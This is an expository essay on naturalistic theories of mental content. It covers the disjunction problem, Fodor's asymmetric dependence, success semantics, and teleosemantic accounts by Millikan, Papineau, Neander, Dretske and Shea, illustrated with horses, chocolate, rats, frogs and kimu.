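Jerry Fodor's standard example, which Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, discusses, shows what goes wrong if we identify a state's content with the information it carries. Suppose that a state of Hana's brain, H, occurs when she sees a horse, but sometimes also when she sees a cow on a dark night. Out of a hundred occurrences, horses cause 95 and cows cause five. Then

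P(horse | H) = 0.95 and P(horse or cow at night | H) = 1.

So H carries the information that there is a horse or a cow at night, but not that there is a horse. If H means "horse or cow at night", Hana was right all hundred times. This is the disjunction problem from the earlier example of Joan and the fox.

We could drop the demand for certainty and say that H represents whatever it correlates with most closely. But H probably responds more reliably to horses nearby in daylight than to horses in general, so it would mean "horse nearby in daylight". If we avoid this by allowing weaker correlations, H may again count as representing cows too.

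Alternatively, we could add good light to the channel conditions, since cows don't trigger H in good light. Ryder objects that the right conditions depend on what the state represents. We need light to recognise a tuba, for example, but darkness to recognise a star. We would already have to know that H is about horses to know that it requires good light.

On Dretske's own solution, H acquired the role of carrying the information that there is a horse while Hana was learning to recognise horses. When a cow later triggers H, H fails in that role, and the failure is a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two replies that Fodor made in 1984. One is that there is no clear point at which learning stops. The more serious one is that a cow wandering past on the last night of Hana's training would have triggered H too, so we could equally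 say that she had learned to detect horses or cows at night. Her teacher presumably meant her to learn about horses, but that intention itself has content, which is what we were trying to explain.

(Talk of a role brings in the idea of a function. Many philosophers now use selected functions to repair both upstream and downstream accounts, an approach that *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s.)

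Even if cows never triggered H, we would still need to explain why H is about horses rather than something closer in the causal chain. When Hana sees a horse, H also carries information about the pattern of light on her retinas, just as the fuel gauge carries information about the current in its wire. Fodor replied that no fixed set of sensory patterns accompanies the belief that there is a horse. A whinny, a hoofprint or a remark in any language she understands could produce the belief, and he thought such an open-ended list could not figure in a law, whereas horses could. As Ryder notes, this reply doesn't cover simple perceptual states that respond to a fixed range of stimuli.

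### Asymmetric dependence

In 1987 Fodor proposed a different repair, which he later refined. Instead of looking for special circumstances in which only horses cause H, he compared the causal laws themselves. Cows cause H only because people mistake them for horses, so if horses didn't cause H, cows wouldn't either. But horses would still cause H if cows didn't. The dependence runs in only one direction. In general, a state S means X if

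1. it is a law that Xs cause S;
2. for anything else, Y, that causes S, if Xs did not cause S then Ys would not, but if Ys did not cause S then Xs still would;
3. this dependence holds at the present time and is not just a matter of how the laws came about.

The third condition deals with Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but their salivation doesn't mean food. After training, the bell's effect no longer depends on the food's.

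If the conditions hold, they solve the disjunction problem. H means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night" because the law that horses or cows cause H depends on the law that horses cause H.

The main objection is that we have no reason to expect such dependence unless we already assume that the state has a meaning. H is a chemical and electrical event in Hana's brain, and it would be surprising if a cow could produce that event only because horses can. The natural explanation is that H means "horse" and that Hana takes the cow for a horse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor can't use this explanation, because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning.

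*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* goes further and argues that the laws don't depend on one another in the way Fodor needs. The mechanism by which the right things cause a state generally has a part that the mechanisms for other causes lack, so we can imagine removing that part alone. For example, suppose horses cause a state H because they have a certain outline, and cows cause it because on dark nights they seem to have the same outline. If the outline no longer triggered H, neither animal would cause it, which is the result Fodor wants. But if horses changed shape, they would stop causing H while cows at night went on causing it. Both laws depend on the law that the outline causes H. So if Fodor's conditions give H any content here, that content is the outline, not the horse.

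Fodor emphasised that his conditions were only sufficient for content. An electrode could presumably trigger H whether or not horses did, which violates the second condition, but he could say that the theory doesn't apply there. Ryder thinks this makes the theory much less interesting, because an electrode or a blow to the head could probably trigger almost any brain state, and then the theory might apply to none of them.

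### From a chicken to a theory of belief

The downstream answer goes back to Frank Ramsey's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). In his example, a chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We might say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that the chicken's behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. In general, any actions that are useful if and only if p could count as a belief that p.

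Ramsey's view makes error easy to explain. Suppose a harmless caterpillar looks just like the poisonous ones, so the chicken avoids it too. On the simplest upstream view, the chicken's state now means "poisonous caterpillar or harmless lookalike". On Ramsey's view, the chicken is wrong because it has missed a meal for nothing.

Ramsey applied the idea only to this simple kind of belief and set aside beliefs that people express in words. In 1990 Jamie Whyte extended it to all beliefs, in a theory called success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's formula, which amounts to this: a belief B has the truth condition p if, for every desire D with which B would combine to cause an action A,

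p guarantees that A fulfils D.

If downstream success determines content, a belief's content should be the weakest condition that guarantees the success of the actions it causes. Otherwise "there is water in the glass and it is Tuesday" would qualify equally well as the content of the belief that there is water in the glass.

Suppose we don't yet know the content of the state we have been calling Hana's belief that there is water in the glass. If she wants to clean a paintbrush, the state leads her to dip the brush in the glass. If she wants to stay sober at a party, it leads her to drink from the glass and leave the wine alone. Whether she gets what she wants depends on what is in the glass.

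| Hana's desire | What she does | Water | Gin | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To clean a paintbrush | Dips it in the glass | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled |
| To stay sober | Drinks from the glass, not the wine bottle | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Fulfilled |

Neither desire alone identifies the content, but water is the only one of the three possibilities that guarantees she fulfils both. Gin looks the same as water and might cause the same state, which is a problem for an account that bases content on upstream causes. It isn't a problem for an account based on downstream success, because gin would spoil one of her plans.

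### What makes a desire a desire for chocolate

To fill in the table, we had to know what Hana wanted. If she had wanted to get drunk, gin would have been a better candidate than water. So the account of what beliefs represent uses the content of desires, which also needs explaining.

Success semantics defines a belief's content as the condition under which the actions it causes would satisfy the agent's desires. The obvious way to define a desire's content is as whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. Each definition then relies on the other, and Shojaeenejad (2017) says in *Success Semantics* that this looks like a vicious circle. The definitions also leave too many possibilities open. When Hana takes her umbrella, she may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or she may want to get soaked and believe that umbrellas attract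 rain. Both pairs satisfy both definitions. Interpretationists, who assign beliefs and desires together, use the principle of charity to reject the second pair, but success semantics has no such rule.

In 1991 Whyte tried to escape the circle by finding some "basic" desires whose content doesn't depend on any belief. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the idea. G is what a desire D is for if and only if

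1. D causes an action A, A causes G, and G makes D go away; and
2. D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

For example, Hana wants chocolate and goes to the fridge. Getting chocolate there ends the desire and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she wants chocolate. Both effects are necessary for chocolate to count as what she desired. A glass of sour milk might end her hunger, but it wouldn't make her more likely to drink sour milk the next time she was hungry.

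Whyte first uses extinction and reinforcement to determine the content of basic desires. He then applies the success formula to these desires to find the content of beliefs, and uses those beliefs to determine the content of the remaining desires. The desire to be cremated, for example, can't be basic because the person who has it is dead by the time it is fulfilled and can't learn from its fulfilment.

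Shojaeenejad objects to the first step on the grounds that fake chocolate with the right taste, smell and crunch would end Hana's desire and reinforce her behaviour just as well as real chocolate. On this account, her desire would then be for chocolate or a perfect fake. This is the disjunction problem again, because Whyte is now asking what causes a desire to stop, and the wrong thing can cause that too. A desire can also be satisfied without stopping. If Hana wants to own some chocolate and Nora slips a bar into her bag, Hana has what she wants, but her desire won't go away until she notices.

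Whyte saw both kinds of case and required normal conditions, meaning ones where the result would stay the same however much the person's perception improved. With a better palate, Hana would reject the fake. But with an even better palate, she might come to want only chocolate from one particular valley, which would be a new desire. We apparently need to know what she already wants in order to decide which improvements reveal her desire and which change it.

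Shojaeenejad's solution is to start with simpler desires, such as the desire for a chocolate-like taste, which the fake does fulfil. We can use these desires to work out the content of some simple beliefs, then use those beliefs to work out the content of more complicated desires, and so on. This is a more promising way to break the circle, but everything now rests on sensations, as it does on Ku's account. The theory still has to explain how anyone gets from wanting a taste to wanting chocolate itself.

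Chandler has a further objection, which applies even if the first step succeeds. Suppose Hana believes there is chocolate in the fridge. Whyte's formula requires the truth of this belief to guarantee the fulfilment of *every* desire it would combine with. If it combines only with basic desires, we can't use its content to work out the content of her other desires. If it also combines with, say, her desire that people remember her as generous after her death, we need to know that desire's content before we can use the formula. One could reply, in the spirit of Shojaeenejad's proposal, that at each stage we should use only the desires we already understand. That avoids Chandler's dilemma, but at first it gives the same content to any two beliefs that differ only in how they serve Hana's more complicated desires.

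### Why one true belief seldom guarantees success

Hana may believe that there is chocolate in the fridge, but she won't get any if she is wrong about where the fridge is. As Simon Blackburn put it, there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that misdirects her actions.

Defenders of success semantics reply that we can treat the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. Suppose that

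- B1, B2 and B3 are together enough for action A1 to succeed;
- B1, B4 and B5 are together enough for A2 to succeed;
- B1, B6 and B7 are together enough for A3 to succeed.

The content of B1 is what it contributes in all three cases. This gives us three equations with seven unknowns, so the other beliefs must also be involved in further actions. Since Hana's beliefs combine in many ways, this may well be possible in principle, though nothing guarantees a unique solution.

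A harder problem is that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. The fridge might be locked. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who drinks from a flask he has just filled with water, not knowing that it has a hole. The list of possible obstacles seems endless.

Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will prevent them from succeeding, and that in these cases this belief is false. Nanay thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If a "no-impediment belief" is something we need in order to be motivated, we may not have one, because people often try things they think have only a chance of working. Not believing there is an obstacle is also different from believing there isn't one. But if a no-impediment belief is defined as whatever must be added to make success certain, it is trivial that true beliefs guarantee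 success.

Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggested that the belief is only implicit. In their view, someone who succeeds in drinking from a flask would be justified in believing that it has no hole, even if the thought never occurred to him. González de Prado Salas replies that this gives him the belief only when he succeeds, whereas the theory requires him to have had a false belief when he fails.

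Shojaeenejad adapts a weaker view from Nanay, on which true beliefs only make success more likely. This is more realistic, but it can put too much into a belief's content. Water in the glass makes it more likely that Hana will get her drink, but water in an uncracked glass on a steady table makes it more likely still. If her belief represents whatever makes success most likely, its content will include all the conditions that are good for acting. The example of horses in daylight raised a similar problem, since H's content could have included all the conditions that are good for seeing.

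People can also succeed with false beliefs. González de Prado Salas imagines someone who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte replies that a belief must be true if *all* the actions it might lead to are to succeed. This seems right, since the man would miss the train if he went by the station clock instead.

### What each account explains

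A purely upstream account has trouble explaining why Hana's belief is about the water and not about the light on her retinas. On a downstream account, her belief is about the water because quenching her thirst depends on there being water in the glass, and the pattern of light would be no use to her without it. The downstream account also distinguishes the two thermostats and explains why the reflection on Hana's spectacles, which guides nothing she does, isn't a belief.

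Desires are also easier to understand by their effects than by their causes. Water doesn't usually cause the desire for water; if anything, the lack of it does. A causal theorist can reply that Hana's desire and her belief both involve a concept of water, which gets its content from the water she has seen and drunk. That may explain why the desire is about water, but not why it is a desire, or why drinking the water fulfils it and spilling the water doesn't.

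The upstream account explains why a believer's success isn't just luck. When the fault throws Hana's arm forward at random, the movement would get her a glass if and only if one were within reach. A purely downstream account therefore seems to make the faulty state a belief, usually false, that a glass is there. An upstream account avoids this result because glasses play no part in producing the state. Ramsey's chicken is a more convincing believer partly because its past experiences with the caterpillars cause it to avoid them, which is an upstream fact.

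Upstream facts also matter for beliefs that have little to do with action. Dretske notes that light from a distant star carries information about what the star is made of. An astronomer who analyses this light may come to believe that the star contains helium. We can start to explain the content of her belief by looking at what she detected. To explain it by downstream success, we would have to find desires that the belief could help her fulfil, such as winning a bet about the star.

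## Teleosemantics: content from selected function

Teleosemantics borrows from biology the distinction between what a thing is for and its other effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is what it is for. Upstream and downstream accounts of content need a distinction like this because each has to pick out the few causes or effects of a state that fix what it represents.

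Most teleosemanticists explain a trait's function by its history. Animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. Those hearts also thumped, but silent hearts would have worked just as well, so thumping is not the heart's function. In general, the selected function of a trait is the past effect that explains why the trait survived or spread.

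Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, give two reasons for understanding functions in this way. First, a trait's function then explains why the trait exists. Stag beetles have huge mandibles because such mandibles helped earlier males fight one another. Second, a trait can have a function it fails to perform, because its function depends on its history rather than its present condition. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping.

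Teleosemantics explains false beliefs as failures of function too, though a failure needn't be rare or involve anything broken. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilising eggs is their function. He also discusses vervet monkeys, which have a special alarm call for eagles that makes other monkeys look up. Suppose they call at the slightest sign, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. To add some invented numbers, suppose that a wasted glance costs a monkey 1, and that failing to look up when there is an eagle costs 500. If p is the probability of an eagle, it pays to look up when

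500p > 1 − p,

which is true when p is above about 0.002. The system is therefore worth having even if 99 calls in a hundred are false alarms. But its benefits all come from the hundredth call, since glancing at a cloud does a monkey no good. So Papineau concludes that the call means there is an eagle, and that most of the calls are false.

### A rat learns what to eat

Natural selection over many generations might explain how monkeys came to represent eagles, but it can't directly explain how people represent microwave ovens and traffic lights, which did not exist while our ancestors were evolving. This is the problem of novel contents. Garson and Papineau reply that selection also happens inside a single brain during its lifetime. They imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not.

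1. One of the rat's neurons, N1, tends to fire when there is something red, and another, N2, when there is something blue. Both connect to a third neuron, NT, which makes the rat eat. The connection (or synapse) from N1 to NT is S1, and the one from N2 is S2.
2. The rat comes across something red. N1 fires and activates S1, and the rat eats and gets food.
3. The rat comes across something blue. N2 fires and activates S2, and the rat tries to eat but gets nothing.
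4. As a result, the rat's brain keeps S1 and eliminates S2.
5. S1 now has a function, because one of its effects explains why it survived and S2 didn't.
6. The activation of S1 now has a content, which is whatever has to be the case for the behaviour it causes to succeed.

Garson and Papineau say that the function of S1 is to cause feeding. But S2 also caused feeding, so this can't fully explain why only S1 survived. The feeding S1 caused led to food, so it seems better to say that S1's function is to make the rat eat when food is there. Their account allows functions that include a condition like this. For example, the pineal gland has the function of producing melatonin when the light dims.

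The vehicle is the release of neurotransmitter at S1, not the synapse itself. Suppose the rat later finds a red plastic bead, S1 becomes active, and the rat bites the bead. S1 still has its function, but this time its activation doesn't lead to food. If that activation means that something edible is there, the rat has made a mistake. Because functions depend on history, S1's activation in step 2 had no content yet, and no state of Swampman would have content either.

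The example is simplified, but brains may well work in a similar way. In the 1950s, Olds and Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains when given the chance. Later research showed that the important neurons were those that release dopamine in the midbrain. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons signal unexpected rewards. The dopamine may then strengthen whichever synapses helped produce the rewarded behaviour, though Garson and Papineau admit that this step is less well understood. They add that the same reasoning applies to whole groups of synapses.

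### Selection without copying

Natural selection normally works on things that reproduce, but S1 doesn't reproduce and merely lasts longer than S2. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objects that this is sorting, not selection. Rocks on a beach are sorted too, since the hard ones take longer to wear away. If lasting longer because of some property gave that property a function, the hardness of rocks would have a function.

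Garson and Papineau deny that synapses reproduce, even though a successful synapse may bring its neuron the nourishment it needs to form more of them. A woman's first child might bring her so much joy that she decides to have another, but that doesn't make the first child a parent of the second. They think it is arbitrary to require copying at all. On their view, a trait's function is the effect that helped it to reproduce or persist, compared with others in the same population. Synapses form a population in the relevant sense because they can compete, but the rocks don't, since how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others.

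This is a good answer to Kingsbury, but it shows that the story of the rat is incomplete. As it stands, S2 might have disappeared for lack of reward even if S1 had never existed. The two synapses must also compete for something, such as influence over NT. There is some evidence that real synapses do, since the neuroscientists Garson and Papineau cite describe dopamine as changing the level of competition in a brain region that affects behavioural choices.

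Garson and Papineau mention that neural selection also differs from the rocks because it can build on its own results. In zebrafish, nerve fibres from the eye compete for places in the brain, and a winner can grow new branches and make new connections. But Garson and Papineau don't insist that selection must build on its results to produce functions. The dark wings of Manchester's peppered moths arguably have the function of camouflage, although this simple trait may not have evolved by accumulating improvements.

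Teleosemantics can also explain novel contents without selection inside the brain. Chameleons evolved a mechanism that matches their skin to the background. If a chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that no chameleon has met before, its new colour still has the function of hiding it against that yellow. Ruth Millikan calls this a derived function, because it derives from the function of the mechanism that produced the colour. Garson and Papineau accept that some kinds of learning work like this. If a dog often hears a bell before its food arrives, its neurons for bells and food become connected because they fire together, whatever effects the connection has. The connection has a derived function, and represents that food will follow the bell.

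Since the mechanism for learning from rewards also evolved, perhaps S1 has only a derived function too. Garson and Papineau argue against this by citing addiction. Certain drugs release dopamine directly, so the brain keeps the synapses that led to taking them, even without any biological reward. Garson and Papineau find it natural to say that the resulting behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug, although the learning mechanism did not evolve to produce it. One could just as naturally say that the mechanism has gone wrong and the behaviour has no function. Not much depends on this, because the rat's state has a novel content either way.

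### "Edible" or "red"

N1 fires because something is red, so it may seem odd to say that the activation of S1 represents something edible. That claim depends on whether content comes from the producer or the consumer. The producer is the mechanism that makes a representation, here the rat's visual system up to N1. The consumer is the mechanism that uses the representation to guide behaviour, here NT and the feeding movements it controls.

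Papineau explains a representation's content by how its consumer, the system that uses it, responds to it. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve a result E, then R represents the condition C that ensures B will achieve E. For the rat, B is eating, E is taking in something nutritious, and C is that there is something edible. Papineau thinks this preserves the idea that a representation means what its user takes it to mean. The consumer "interprets" the representation by acting, not by having another thought that would itself need interpreting, so there is no regress.

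Millikan's view is similar. She considers the past occasions that explain why such consumers exist today, and asks what the representation had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to do its job in the usual way. Many philosophers therefore call hers a consumer theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she rejects this label, and her more recent work emphasizes the producer more.

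Karen Neander thought the producer determines content, at least for perception. Selection can favour a mechanism for responding to something only if the mechanism can respond to it. N1 is sensitive to colour but not to nutritional value, so its function is to respond to red things, and the activation of S1 represents something red. Neander would agree that S1 survived only because red things fed the rat. But in her view this explains how the state came to have its content, and isn't part of that content.

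| What activates S1 | If the content is "edible" | If the content is "red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red berry | True | True |
| A red plastic bead | False | True |
| A green berry, through a fault in N1 | True, by luck | False |
| A blue bead, through a fault in N1 | False | False |

Both views allow for misrepresentation, but they differ on when it happens. On Neander's view, a rat that bites a red bead has seen it correctly, even though the bead isn't food.

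She holds this view mainly because contents like "red" are more useful for explaining how perception works. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, discusses the T5.2 cells in a toad's brain, which fire when something worm-shaped comes into view. The toad then tries to catch it. Other cells excite or inhibit the T5.2 cells, and the balance between these influences makes them sensitive to this shape. They also fire at a kind of red earthworm that toads find distasteful. Saying that the T5.2 cells represent something worm-shaped helps explain how the toad's visual system processes what it sees, while saying that they represent prey helps explain why snapping is an appropriate thing for the toad to do. Collier concludes that they represent both, since they have the function of varying with both.

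This implies that when a toad sees one of the distasteful earthworms, the same state is true as a representation of something worm-shaped and false as a representation of prey. That may be acceptable for toads, but it would be harder to accept that Hana's belief about the glass was true and false at once.

A producer theory must also explain why S1 represents red things rather than the light they reflect onto the rat's retinas, since N1 responds to that light too. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to the light because it was a means of responding to the things, and not the other way round. Consumer theorists can say more simply that light doesn't feed a rat. However, past rats usually found their food by the light it reflected, so the light was arguably also needed on the occasions that Millikan considers. Papineau's formula has less trouble with this, because a berry eaten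 in the dark would still nourish the rat.

### What the frog snaps at

The most famous example in this debate is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, such things are often flies. The brain state that triggers the tongue might represent a fly, frog food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which. If the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were always flies, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

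The usual reply to Fodor is that selection depends on causes. Hearts that pump also thump, but only the pumping caused hearts to spread. Similarly, frogs benefited from catching food rather than from catching small, dark things as such, since a frog gains nothing from swallowing a speck of dirt. But this doesn't fully answer Fodor, because frogs caught food *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, and both facts help explain why frogs have the mechanism.

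The explanation also continues after the frog catches the fly. The frog swallows it, absorbs its nutrients, and survives to reproduce. We could therefore equally say that the state represents something that will fill the stomach, or even something that will help the frog have offspring.

Papineau answers this second problem with Neander's notion of a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have within the larger system. Hearts and lungs both help to deliver oxygen to the body, but the heart's specific function is to pump blood. If no oxygen arrives because the lungs have failed, the heart has not malfunctioned. Likewise, the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects. If the frog can't swallow or digest what it catches, some other system has failed. We need to mention the visual signal only to explain how the prey-catching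 system works, so the signal belongs to that system and represents a flying insect. Papineau had earlier argued that the signal's content was indeterminate, but this argument changed his mind.

It is a reasonable way to exclude the later stages, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the earlier ones. Neander herself concluded that the signal represents a small, dark thing. She assumed that an unhelpful environment alone can't make any part of a healthy animal fail to perform its function, so a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud has made no error. Papineau rejects this assumption, and the example of sperm seems to support him.

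Consumer theorists also disagree slightly with one another. Millikan says the frog represents frog food, whereas Papineau says it represents a flying insect. If a frog caught a fly with no nourishment, Papineau would presumably say that the frog was right and Millikan that it was wrong.

Neander objected that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A fly does a frog no good if it carries a disease, or if a crow is standing nearby, so on Millikan's theory perhaps the frog represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states that correspond to these conditions only if what reached its eyes carried information about infections and crows, which it didn't. Her reply seems right, but it means that facts about the system that produces the state restrict its content even on her theory.

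Paul Pietroski invented a harder case, about creatures called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red things. Those who inherit the mutation enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On a consumer theory, B means that there are no snorf around. But as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. The kimu might not even recognise a snorf if they saw one. Pietroski thinks it is much more natural to say that they see red things and like them.

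Papineau replies that B's content depends on what else B does. If B only ever leads the kimu away from the snorf, it isn't so strange to say that B represents safety from them. But if the kimu also use B to find apples and avoid blood, its content must be a condition that makes all these activities succeed, which might well be that something is red. In the same way, Hana's various desires helped to show that her belief was about water. This suggests that a state's content becomes more definite as the state serves more purposes, and the activation of S1 serves only one.

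### Desires, beliefs and states that are both

Hana's belief can serve many purposes because it combines with different desires. Success semantics needed the contents of desires to work out those of beliefs, and it was hard to see where the contents of desires came from. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* gives each its own condition:

- A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that explains why past selection favoured that desire, or the ability to form desires of that type.
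- A belief's truth condition, as in success semantics, is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it is acting with.

Desires like Hana's desire for water exist because they led her ancestors to drink water. Drinking helped them survive, but the desire's specific function is to produce drinking rather than survival. If Hana drinks and her stomach fails to absorb the water, she has still got what she wanted. Beliefs have no particular results of their own, and selection favoured them because they helped to satisfy whatever desires were active at the time.

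This removes the circularity and works well for thirst, but it works less well for learned desires. If Hana learned to want chocolate because eating it was rewarding, a perfect fake would have been just as rewarding, so the fake-chocolate objection to Jamie Whyte's account of desire seems to apply here too.

A common objection to the condition on beliefs is that some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Perhaps people evolved a tendency to believe before a battle that they won't be hurt, so that they wouldn't flinch. The belief is then supposed to occur even when they *will* be hurt, so its truth condition seems to include such cases. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions. It stops people flinching, and like all beliefs, it guides them towards satisfying their desires. Only the second function determines its content. For example, Cuthbert Coward would rather remain unscathed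 than win the battle. If someone persuades him that he won't be hurt, he may well fight, but he won't get what he wants unless the belief is true.

Papineau's reply assumes that people really have a system in which beliefs guide the pursuit of desires, and he thinks our behaviour shows that we do. If evolution had made us aim directly at leaving as many descendants as possible, we would stop eating chocolate once we knew that it only made us fat. If we had only fixed routines, as insects mostly do, we couldn't work out that the new shop round the corner might sell it. Frogs seem to lack a belief-desire system. A frog uses separate channels of sensory information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape looming threats, and damage to its visual system can affect some of these abilities and not others.

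Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses a similar contrast to explain what makes a state a belief or a desire. She begins with a version of Anscombe's example of the two lists. A representation is directive if it has the function of guiding whatever uses it to bring about its satisfaction condition, as a blueprint does. It is descriptive if its truth condition must hold for it to guide its users successfully in the way they were designed to be guided. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive. Desires can have their directive function even if most are never satisfied, because a state can have a function it seldom performs.

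Some representations both describe the world and direct behavior. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come and eat. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive, because it can do this only if there is food there. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyus", after a creature in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She stresses that they are simpler than beliefs and desires, not combinations of the two. The chicks don't need to form a belief about food, remember that they want to eat, and infer that they should go to the hen. A pure description can guide action only when combined with a goal. An animal that couldn't combine the two by inference would have no use for either, so on Millikan's view an animal must be capable of some practical reasoning before it can have beliefs or desires.

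By this standard, the activation of S1 is neither a belief nor a desire. It represents that there is something edible and makes the rat eat, and in Garson and Papineau's description no reasoning comes in between.

The requirement of reasoning matters because the definitions alone may not distinguish beliefs from desires. Even Hana's belief must lead to some behaviour to be useful, and even her desire can succeed only in favourable circumstances. Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test for directive states. They must help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome as conditions vary, and their contribution must be separable from any particular behaviour. Hana's desire for water passes this test because it might lead her to the glass, the tap or a shop. The activation of S1 fails because it can only make the rat eat. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive states much more sparingly.

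### Requiring both causes and effects

Some teleosemantic theories require a state to have the right upstream connections and the right downstream ones. On the theory that Fred Dretske presented in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, a state R represents a condition F if

1. R indicated F while the animal was learning, which means that under the conditions of the time, R occurred only if F did;
2. R came to cause a certain movement;
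3. R came to cause this movement because it indicated F.

Before the rat learns anything, N1's firing merely indicates that something red is present, which in this environment is also edible. Learning then gives N1 control over eating because of what its firing indicates. From then on, N1 has the function of indicating this and can fail to do so.

These conditions exclude the fault that throws Hana's arm forward at random, because it indicates nothing about glasses. They also exclude the reflection of the glass on her spectacles, which indicates a glass but controls no movement. The third condition is meant to explain how content can matter to behaviour. Unlike the meaning of the soprano's words, what N1's firing indicated during learning helps to explain the firing's effect, which is to make the rat eat. Dretske thought that only learning could give a state this kind of explanatory content.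 If a frog is born with the connections that make it snap, nothing its own states have indicated explains why it has them.

However, Dretske's notion of indication allows no exceptions. If the rat had come across a single red bead while it was learning, N1's firing would not have indicated food, so the firing couldn't have gained control of eating *because* it indicated food. Millikan's theory requires only that the state corresponded to food often enough to be useful.

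Dretske's theory also has trouble assigning definite contents, as he recognised in 1986 when discussing the magnetic bacteria. Someone holding a bar magnet could lead them up into toxic water. The bacteria would then be misrepresenting if their internal magnets have the function of indicating safe water, but working perfectly if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that contents are definite only in creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then there is no fixed list of more immediate causes that the state could indicate instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list will be complete at death, when learning stops. Dretske later seems to have dropped this kind of learning as a general requirement for content.

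Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines the two directions differently. The account starts with a system's "task functions", which are outcomes that the system produces across a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised. The process might be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own persistence. On this account, the system produces these outcomes by exploiting a relation between its internal states and the outside world. The relation might be a correlation, as between N1's firing and edible things, or a correspondence in structure, as with the map in a rat's hippocampus, where relations among neural states match relations among places. The relation that directly explains how the system performs its task fixes the content of the internal states.

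In Garson and Papineau's example, N1's firing correlates with both red things and edible things. If the rat's task is to get food, the correlation with edible things explains its success directly, while the correlation with red things explains it only because red things are edible. Shea's account therefore seems to favour "edible", as Millikan's and Papineau's do. But it gives upstream facts a larger role than a pure consumer theory does, because a state that led to food without correlating with anything useful would not represent food.

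### Whether selected functions can explain belief

Shea sets beliefs, desires and conscious states aside. His book's epigraph is a remark by Martin Davies that correlation and function might explain well what simpler states are about but are unlikely to work for beliefs. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and claim that teleosemantics explains only a relation between cognitive states and the world that falls short of content.

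Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that this objection combines two requirements, that states with content can be true or false and that content distinguishes between different ways of thinking of the same thing. For example, a child might notice that a shape has three straight sides without noticing that it has three angles, though any closed shape with one has the other. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first requirement and doesn't have to meet the second. This is plausible for rats and frogs, but a theory of belief must eventually explain cases like the child's. One option is that the child's two thoughts have the same truth condition but different vehicles, which play different roles in the child's thinking.

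Beliefs and desires are also far more varied than the states of frogs. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree when the stars are bright, wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire because of its results. Papineau could say that the concepts in the desire got their contents from more ordinary beliefs and desires, and that people can recombine these concepts. But then he needs to explain which desires get their contents as wholes and which get them from their parts.

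Millikan would say that the desire has a derived function. The mechanism that forms desires has the function of producing states that guide people towards fulfilling them, so even a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards has a function. But the chameleon's new colour has a derived function because a rule matches colours to backgrounds, so some rule must also match each new desire to its object. For a desire as complicated as the one about the magnolia tree, this rule must surely depend on the concepts involved.

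Garson and Papineau, drawing on Millikan's later work, suggest that concepts undergo selection too. Suppose someone has one concept, R, for both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. He eats candyfloss and judges that R is sweet, then eats fibreglass and judges that R isn't sweet. Because his judgments contradict each other, he gives up the concept or splits it in two. The concepts that survive tend to be those that track a single thing. This process could work for things that never existed in our evolutionary past, and it doesn't depend on an immediate reward such as food. But avoiding contradictions doesn't seem enough to fix a concept's content, because someone who had the same concept for candyfloss and a perfect imitation of it might never contradict himself.

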